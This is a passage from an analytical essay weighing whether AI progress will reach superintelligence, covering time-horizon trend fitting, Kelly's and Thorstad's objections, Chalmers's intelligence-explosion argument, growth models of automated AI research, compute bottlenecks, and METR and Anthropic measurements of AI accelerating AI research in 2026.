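Well before its midpoint, a logistic curve with ceiling K, growth rate r and midpoint m is approximately K e^(−rm) e^(rt), which is exponential growth. K and m appear only in the combination K e^(−rm), so we can't estimate them separately from early data. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged.

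The growth rate at any moment is r(1 − H/K), so the warning the data would give can be calculated. Suppose the horizon started out doubling every 3.6 months, is now at 40 hours, and has a ceiling of 400 hours, or ten weeks' work. At a tenth of its ceiling, it would still be growing at 90 percent of its original rate, doubling every four months. METR could not reliably detect so small a change, since the uncertainty range for its early 2026 estimate was about 3.3 to 4.9 months. Yet about 11 months later the growth rate would have fallen to half its original value, and the horizon would never reach a working year.

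METR gives the same reason on its time horizons page for not fitting an S-curve to its data. It has seen no sign of growth slowing, so it would have data for only the left side of the curve, and small differences in that data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

Defenders of the trend can fairly reply that data consistent with a ceiling of 400 hours are also consistent with one of 400,000, so the possibility of a bend is no evidence that one is near. People have predicted nearby bends before. In July 2025, Brookings wrote that large language models no longer showed the exponential improvement of 2022 and 2023, and that the industry seemed to recognise that training ever larger models had hit a wall. In August, METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Fifteen months later, the best models' horizon was about a working week, more than four doublings longer.

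A rule proposed by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott offers a crude way to quantify the reply. If the present is a random moment in the life of a trend that has lasted N doublings so far, the chance that it lasts at least n more is N / (N + n). GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, so the horizon has doubled about 16 times since. Another 5.6 doublings would take it to a working year, and the rule gives that a chance of about 74 percent. But the rule ignores all evidence about what drives the trend.

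Evidence about those causes would be a better reason to expect the trend to bend than the general fact that growth ends. *METR Time Horizons* points out that continuing to scale up computing power at the recent rate would cost trillions of dollars after 2030, which makes the doubling time even more important. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach a working year in 2028, before cost becomes a pressing limit. At seven months, it would get there in 2030, just as funding was becoming difficult. At one doubling a year, it would have to keep growing for years after 2030 to get there.

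Another possible cause is that current methods are not good enough. Brookings cites a survey of 475 AI researchers, reported by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. They pointed to weaknesses in areas such as long-term planning and learning continually from experience. The survey is a serious reason to doubt that one method will be enough to reach general intelligence, but it is weaker evidence about the field as a whole, because companies change their methods. When returns from training larger models seemed to be shrinking in 2024, companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, and METR's trend got faster. A long run of exponential growth can consist of several S-curves, each starting before the last one has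 flattened.

### Whether progress would stop at human level

Some critics suspect that the limit of intelligence is below superintelligence. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on the blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly asks what evidence there is that the limit "is not us". He expects intelligence to have a limit because every other physical quantity seems to have one, and he sees no reason to put it far above humans.

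In at least some kinds of thinking, AI has already passed the human level without slowing down at that point. In October 2015, the Go program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one, and around the end of that year an improved version won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without studying any human games and won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee. People had played Go for thousands of years and had evidently not come close to the limit of what was possible.

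Protein structure is a different sort of example, because there was hardly a human level to pass. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. No one can work out that shape by looking at the sequence, and finding it in the laboratory could take months or years. In 2020 the AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the structures in a blind test with accuracy close to that of laboratory methods. The human brain evolved under pressures unrelated to protein folding, so there is no obvious reason why human ability should mark the limit of how well protein structures can be predicted.

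These cases are good evidence against a general barrier at the human level, but weaker evidence about tasks where feedback is scarce. AlphaGo could play itself millions of times, and each game had a clear winner. AlphaFold was trained on a large public archive of protein structures that biologists had spent decades working out. No such archive of correct answers exists for questions like which research project to fund. Kelly similarly argues that in science, no amount of thinking about existing data will replace experiments that nobody has done.

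Kelly also objects to the idea of general superiority, arguing that intelligence is a collection of many abilities and that being good at some means being worse at others. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but this doesn't make it smarter than humans in general. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a group beat people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

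Kelly is probably right that intelligence cannot be measured on a single scale, but superintelligence does not require one. An AI system would be superintelligent if it were better than the best humans at nearly every kind of cognitive work, and a system can be better at many things by containing many parts. For example, a language model that is mediocre at chess can run the chess engine Stockfish. Combining software is much easier than building a single machine that can both sprint and perform surgery. The comparison with physical machines therefore does not show that general superiority is impossible, but it is a useful warning against inferring it from superiority in only a few fields.

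### Superhuman at mathematics, behind freelancers at other work

In November 2026, AI demonstrated its superiority in one field. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (grids of numbers) takes about n³ operations by the schoolbook method. Over several decades, mathematicians had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the true minimum to be 2. In October, OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, which outside researchers have since re-proved. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) reports that on 24 November the company released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better. For matrices with a million rows, ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 2.25 means roughly 30 trillion operations instead of the schoolbook method's million trillion.

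The AI had improved on decades of expert work and shown that many experts' expectations were wrong. By any reasonable standard, its performance on this problem was superhuman.

The Remote Labor Index gives a very different picture. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) to measure how much paid freelance work AI agents can do. It covers 240 real projects in fields such as architecture, video production and game design, and the median project took the human professional 11.5 hours. An agent's score is the share of projects on which human judges rate its work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 percent. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent.

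GPT-6 Astra's results show how uneven a single model can be. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. The model is also one of those that can do week-long tasks on METR's tests. For a model with a 40-hour horizon and a β of 1, METR's formula predicts success on 78 percent of tasks that take a person 11.5 hours. But on freelance projects of about that length, clients would have been better off with the professional's work about four times out of five.

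Even within the fields where models are strongest, the leader varies. Before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra overtook it, GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on Epoch's index, at 166, and a record 170 for mathematics. In software engineering it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. These differences are small, and both models were near the top in both fields. The gap is much larger between work that a computer can check, as in these two fields, and work that a client has to look at.

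The argument depends on whether the weaker abilities are only behind or are also improving more slowly. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields, starting from different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon is a thousandth of software's is ten doublings behind. If it improves at the same rate as software, it would reach today's software horizon in three years at 3.6 months per doubling, or in almost six years at seven months per doubling.

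There is some evidence that rates of progress differ between tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the speed-up since 2024 is concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies have targeted. Another test, WeirdML V2, did not show the same acceleration. Epoch suggests that this may be because companies had not focused their training on that kind of problem. However, it had only about a year of earlier results on the test, too little to be confident that progress had not sped up.

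The Remote Labor Index gives the trend stronger support. Its projects are hard for a computer to score, yet the best result rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in just over a year. The odds of success rose 27-fold, from about one success for every 39 failures to about seven for every ten. Another 27-fold increase at the same pace would bring the score to 95 percent by the end of 2027. That forecast rests on only two points, and the remaining projects may be harder, but the rise is still evidence that progress is not confined to mathematics and code.

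Even so, a score of 100 percent would only mean that AI does these projects at least as well as the freelancers who were paid for them. The index cannot record how much better the AI's work is, and it does not compare that work with the best anyone could do. A perfect score could help an employer decide whether to replace freelancers with AI, but it would not show that the AI was a superintelligence.

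## The argument that AI improving AI leads to superintelligence

METR's trend line gives a rate of progress but no reason to expect that rate to hold. An older argument for superintelligence is that once AI systems are better than people at building AI, they will build better systems than people could, and those will build better ones again. This mechanism doesn't depend on how fast AI has progressed so far, so ten years of slow progress would not refute the argument, and two fast years do little to support it. Unlike the trend line, the argument also has a natural threshold, which is the point at which AI becomes better than people at AI research.

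### From Good to Chalmers

Good's 1965 paper defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

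The argument is hard to fault up to the word "unquestionably", because a machine that is better than people at everything is also better at designing machines. But it doesn't establish how much better each new machine would be. Suppose the first machine builds a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, which builds one 5 percent more intelligent, then 2.5 percent, with the gain halving each time. Every machine would be more intelligent than the one that built it, but the total gain would never exceed about 21 percent.

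Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the argument a more careful form. "AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" means one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is his name for the machine that is as far above people as people are above mice. The argument has three premises, each with the proviso "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing intervenes to stop the process:

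1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

It follows that, absent defeaters, AI++ will arrive before too long. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, ought to manage it faster. The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction isn't extendible, but machine learning probably is, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

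The third premise needs the most support. It relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its designers can build one 10 percent more intelligent again, and 49 such steps lead to a hundred times the starting level. The thesis only has to hold for those 49 steps. Chalmers recognises that it might not, and gives the example of successive gains that shrink from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5.

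His evidence for the thesis is thin. He suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as the one between Alan Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone invents the computer or nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns would stay high over a long series of improvements. Thorstad also points out that some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still unable to design a computer. Both objections seem right, so the proportionality thesis remains a conjecture.

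Chalmers also considers what happens if there is no single quantity called intelligence. The argument can then start from any self-amplifying ability, such as programming, but it extends to other abilities only if they improve too. A system could become extraordinarily good at programming without becoming much better at diplomacy. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) build an economic model that separates the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. In the model, only the narrow abilities feed back into AI research. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term. A narrow acceleration would produce a superhuman AI researcher, but not a superintelligence unless that researcher also worked out how to improve the other abilities.

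### What could stop the process

In Chalmers's argument, a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, since people might decide not to build AI+ or stop one another from building it, and an AI+ might see no advantage in creating a successor.

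Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, though far from certain. When he discussed them with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

The phrase "absent defeaters" therefore makes the conclusion weaker than it sounds. Someone could accept every premise and still expect people to stop before superintelligence, because the argument is about what AI systems could do if people let the process run.

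### A model of the feedback loop

Economists and AI researchers now usually discuss the argument with a growth model adapted from the economist Charles Jones's work on innovation. It replaces intelligence with something easier to measure, the level of AI software, written A. If A doubles, developers need only half as much computing power for the same result. The model is

growth rate of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

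Here L is the amount of research labour and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work, which is why *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls it the "stepping-on-toes parameter". The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. As A rises, A^(−β) falls, so the same researchers achieve smaller percentage gains.

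While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose that AI does all of it. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L gives

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if λ/β is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1. For growth to speed up, each doubling of the software has to take less than twice as much effective research as the one before, because the number of AI researchers also doubles each time.

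Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results when β is 1 and the first doubling takes three months.

| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 17 months | 30 months | 5 years |
| Time for infinitely many doublings | 23 months | never | never |

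If λ is 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings together take about 7.7 times as long as the first, so the software would become infinitely good in just under two years. If λ is 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Over the first ten doublings, though, the two loops differ less than these descriptions suggest. Even the fizzling loop improves software a thousandfold in five years. The length of the first doubling matters about as much as whether the doublings get shorter. A fizzling loop whose first doubling took one month would achieve that gain in 20 months, while an accelerating loop whose first doubling took six months would need 35 months.

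Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a reason to expect a fast start. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running it, so the chips that trained one can then run hundreds of thousands of copies. Eth and Davidson estimated that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months. They guessed that fully automating the research might shorten the doubling time to a month or two.

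The ratio λ/β determines whether growth accelerates but not how sharply. A λ of 1.2 is unrealistic if taken literally, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. A λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5 have the same ratio, but each doubling would then take 0.93 times as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings would take 15 times as long as the first one instead of 7.7 times.

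The model also treats software as a single number and assumes that λ and β never change, that AI can replace people at every research task, and that nobody has to wait for a model to finish training or for an experiment to run. Software cannot become infinitely efficient, because every task takes some minimum amount of computation. As software approaches that minimum, λ/β has to fall to zero, and the explosive curve turns into an S-curve.

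A limit of this kind prevents infinite growth but could still allow a thousandfold gain. If returns stayed at 1.2 for ten doublings before falling, the accelerating loop would achieve that gain in 17 months. Forethought sees no good reason to expect the limit to lie just above the level of the first systems that can automate AI research. Training those systems will probably take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs before adulthood, so there should be plenty of room to train them more efficiently.

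### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate λ/β before AI does any of the research. If progress is steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of the effort that goes into it. A field whose software doubles twice for each doubling of its research effort has a ratio of 2. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* focuses on software research because it is arguably the closest available stand-in for AI research. Forethought collects Epoch's central estimates for several fields:

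| Field | Estimate of λ/β |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (how little training data it needs) | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers (checking whether a logical formula can be true) | 3.5 |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. For image recognition, which Forethought considers the most relevant of the five, the estimates range from 0.8 to 2.4. Counting researchers is also a crude measure of research effort, since it leaves out how good they are and what equipment they have.

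Forethought raises the estimate to between 1 and 4 because efficiency figures leave out improvements that give models new abilities. It then lowers the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 because all of this progress happened while computing power was growing, and the loop might have to run without that growth. The final range includes values well below and well above the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the ratio at almost exactly 1. They put the growth of both algorithmic efficiency and research effort, which they define to include computing power as well as staff, at threefold a year. But they also list other estimates of efficiency growth. One study found 2.5-fold growth a year for the initial training of the largest models, which would lower the ratio to 0.83. A 2026 estimate for the whole training process is tenfold, which would raise it to 2.1. The available evidence therefore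 cannot show whether a fully automated loop would speed up or slow down.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) trace the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models. Better measurements would help with only part of the problem, because economists designed the Jones model for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by orders of magnitude within a few years, and nobody has observed whether λ and β stay the same under those conditions.

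To handle this uncertainty, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated many combinations of assumptions in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They assumed that returns worsen as software nears its limits, and that full automation would at first make software progress between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of progress would fit into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that at least ten years would. These probabilities depend on the researchers' judgments about the inputs, but they show that a short burst of fast progress needs much weaker assumptions than a long one.

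### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the fish near the surface are easy to catch and each later one takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs, and in the 2000s to less than one. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would face the same problem, because discoveries get harder to make no matter who is doing the research.

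The growth model already includes this effect as β, so the disagreement is about its size. Thorstad's example of chips favours the other side. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled about four times, a ratio of about 5 and far above the threshold. No explosion followed because chips didn't supply their own researchers, but declining research productivity alone would not have prevented one. Productivity has declined much more steeply in some other fields, such as drug research, and it is unclear whether AI will resemble chips or drug research in the long run.

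The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI did nine-tenths of the work of research instantly, but people still had to do the last tenth at their current speed, research would be only ten times faster. A decade of progress would take a year, but the speed-up would not keep growing.

The speed-up could keep growing if AI also took over more of the remaining work. If the human share fell from a tenth to a twentieth and then to a fortieth, the maximum speed-up would rise from 10 times to 20 and then to 40. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separately models two effects of better technology: AI produces more research with the same computing power, and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks. When the tasks depend on one another, making AI more efficient at the automated ones helps less and less, so the speed-up depends heavily on how quickly the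 human share shrinks.

Thorstad also expects physical limits to interfere. The best transistors are only about ten times the width of an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These are serious problems for a loop that depends on better chips. They matter less for a loop that improves only software and runs on existing chips, though that loop has other limits.

Thorstad's last objection is that large gains in inputs lead to small gains in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and it would be strange to call computers 33 million times more intelligent. The computer scientist Edward Felten makes a similar point with chess. For decades, the hardware running chess programs got exponentially faster and the programs also improved, but the ratings of the best programs rose roughly linearly.

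Part of the answer is that chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has about 10 to 1 odds of winning, and one rated 800 points above has odds of 100 to 1. A linear rise in ratings is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. As with METR's time horizons, whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the unit. Chalmers concedes that his argument fails on some logarithmic measures of intelligence.

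A better answer is that chess programs did not do the research that improved them. Felten's example shows how much performance improves with each doubling of the inputs, but not what happens when better performance makes the next doubling come sooner. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch's data that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch's index. In a loop where each doubling took 0.87 times as long as the last, the score would rise faster and faster, even though each doubling still added the same 4.5 points.

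This answer works only if AI research labour grows in proportion to software efficiency. If doubling A only made each AI researcher better by a fixed amount, research labour would grow far more slowly than A, and the loop would fizzle for any β above zero. The proportional growth comes from running more copies. Felten and Thorstad's argument is therefore good against a single machine that gets smarter by thinking about its own design, but weaker against millions of AI researchers whose numbers double.

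The modest size of each gain still affects how capable AI becomes through this loop. A thousandfold improvement in software would add about 45 points to the index, a little more than twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. That is a lot of progress, but the index doesn't define a score that would count as superintelligence.

Thorstad's argument is also about Chalmers's AI++, a much higher bar than superintelligence. He concedes that falling research productivity may not much hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Superintelligence might be that close, and if so, the loop of AI improving AI could reach it and still stall long before AI++.

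### Whether computing power caps the loop

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If the number of chips is fixed, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run.

Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. With labour L and experimental computing power E equally important, a standard formula for research output is

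R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose that L rises a hundredfold while E stays the same. If σ is 2, output rises about 30-fold, because clever researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. If σ is 0.5, output almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it. If σ is close to zero, extra labour adds almost nothing without extra computing power.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how companies respond when computing power gets cheaper relative to researchers. If companies shift their spending heavily towards the cheaper input, the two are good substitutes.

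Whitfill and Wu's answer depended on how they specified the inputs. In their baseline model, which counts all research computing power alike, labour and computing power are substitutes, and a software-only explosion remains possible. Another version instead counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. Such experiments need more computing power as models grow. In this version, they found a σ near zero, which would stop the loop almost at once.

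With data from only four companies, it is hard to choose between these results statistically. The choice depends on how often researchers need large experiments, and there is evidence on both sides. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. Better researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear.

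On the other side, Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that improvements to algorithms have mostly helped at large scale. They illustrate an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the level of the algorithms, and T is the computing power used for training. In this case, once A exceeds T, improving the algorithms further adds nothing. But they also suggest that researchers may have concentrated on algorithms for large scales because they expected computing power to keep growing, and could look for other kinds of algorithms if that growth stopped.

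Training time could slow the loop even if experiments didn't. Frontier models can take months to train, and each generation of AI researchers may have to wait for the next to be trained. Forethought replies that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to train faster. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, a company could cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain to put into a better model. Training time would then delay an explosion without necessarily preventing it, though each generation would be a smaller step than if the whole gain had gone into a better model.

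Fixed computing power is a simplifying assumption. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, slightly faster than the threefold growth in research effort that Cunningham and colleagues assume. So even if experiments were a strict bottleneck, research could keep expanding at roughly its present rate as long as companies kept adding chips at this pace. Progress would then look more like a continuation of the current trend than an intelligence explosion.

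### When AI does only part of the research

All of these estimates concern a loop in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop could sustain its own acceleration while people still do much of the work. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research gain from capability × capability gain from software > 1

They again set the return to research at 1, and they estimate from Epoch's data that the capability gain from software is about 6.5. For acceleration to sustain itself, the research gain from capability then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. This means a model one point higher on Epoch's index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

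Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 percent, based on a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported, spread over the 16 points that Claude models gained from early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a lower one would put the loop even further below the threshold.

But the threshold depends on uncertain estimates. If the return to research were 2.1 instead of 1, the required gain would fall to about 7 percent, so a gain of 9 percent would be enough. The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

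## Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The fourfold productivity gain in that calculation comes from a March 2026 poll by Anthropic. The company asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question and because METR has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

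METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, which the company had used to argue that its AI was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted the conclusion but criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Such surveys can show that staff find AI very useful, but they are weak evidence for any particular number. Anthropic has also published several measurements of what its staff and models produce.

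### Code, experiments and judgment

The simplest of these measurements counts code. Before Anthropic launched its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company added to its main codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80 percent, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) cites an October securities filing in which Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, and that engineers contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

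Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. The newer figure is even less reliable as a measure of productivity. If the two figures are comparable, code per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter, but no estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving rose nearly as much. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years, but the fixes, though useful, did not bring Anthropic's next model four years closer.

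Tests of research ability are more relevant to the feedback loop. One, which Anthropic runs routinely, measures how much a model can speed up training code. The 52-fold speedup on this test, however, depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, so Anthropic recommends using the test to compare models with each other and with people rather than relying on the figure itself.

A broader experiment had Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of zero meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100 percent meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents reached 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power, and they designed every experiment themselves. However, people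 had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents also worked ten times as many hours as the researchers, assuming each researcher worked 40 hours.

Anthropic thinks people are still better than Claude at research judgment, which includes choosing problems and recognising dead ends. To measure part of this ability, it used real sessions from early 2026 in which researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. Another Claude model, which was given the session's outcome, then judged whether the AI's idea or the researcher's was better. It favoured the idea from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025,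 51 percent of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64 percent.

It is easier to beat people at moments chosen because they were about to go wrong. As a check, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, and there the models won only about 20 percent of the time. Suppose that a share f of a researcher's decisions are like the first group and the rest are like the second. The chance that Claude has the better idea is then

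0.64f + 0.20(1 − f)

This is above one half only if f is above 68 percent. So Claude would have had the better idea more than half the time only if Anthropic's researchers took a wrong turn at about two in three decisions, which is hard to believe. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is still good evidence of improvement, because every model was tested on the same moments.

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, estimates more directly how much of the work AI does. It reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind this estimate, which doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did its share instantly and people did the other 74 percent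 at their old speed, the work as a whole would be only about 1.35 times as fast.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All of these figures come from a company preparing to sell shares to the public. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic also invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the review from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the METR team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague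 without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

METR's main measurement, published on 5 November, uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. On that index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

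METR also guessed that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. The table applies that share to each of METR's estimates, assuming the share is the same for all of them.

| METR's analysis | Pace relative to before | Pace with only AI's share of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative result | 1.1 | 1.08 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.32 |
| Main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 | 1.72 |
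| Highest alternative result | 2.9 | 2.52 |

The range around METR's main estimate of 1.9 is too wide to rely much on the exact figure. It runs from AI hardly affecting the pace of progress to AI already contributing more to progress than everything else combined.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be helping researchers by more than a factor of two. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. For the total to double from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast. If algorithms contributed more than computing power to begin with, the factor is a little lower, and Cotra uses a range of two to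 three.

Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the number of experiments follows its earlier trend, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour. Making that progress two to three times faster therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra's final guess is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold. The agreement is encouraging, but self-reports have a poor record, and Cotra's figure assumes that AI caused the doubling.

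Outsiders have almost no way to check that assumption. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic explained that publishing this material could speed up other AI developers. That reason is plausible, but the removal leaves the public relying on METR's judgment for the 80 percent figure. METR found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

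Even the measured acceleration relies partly on models the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, one could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to defend.

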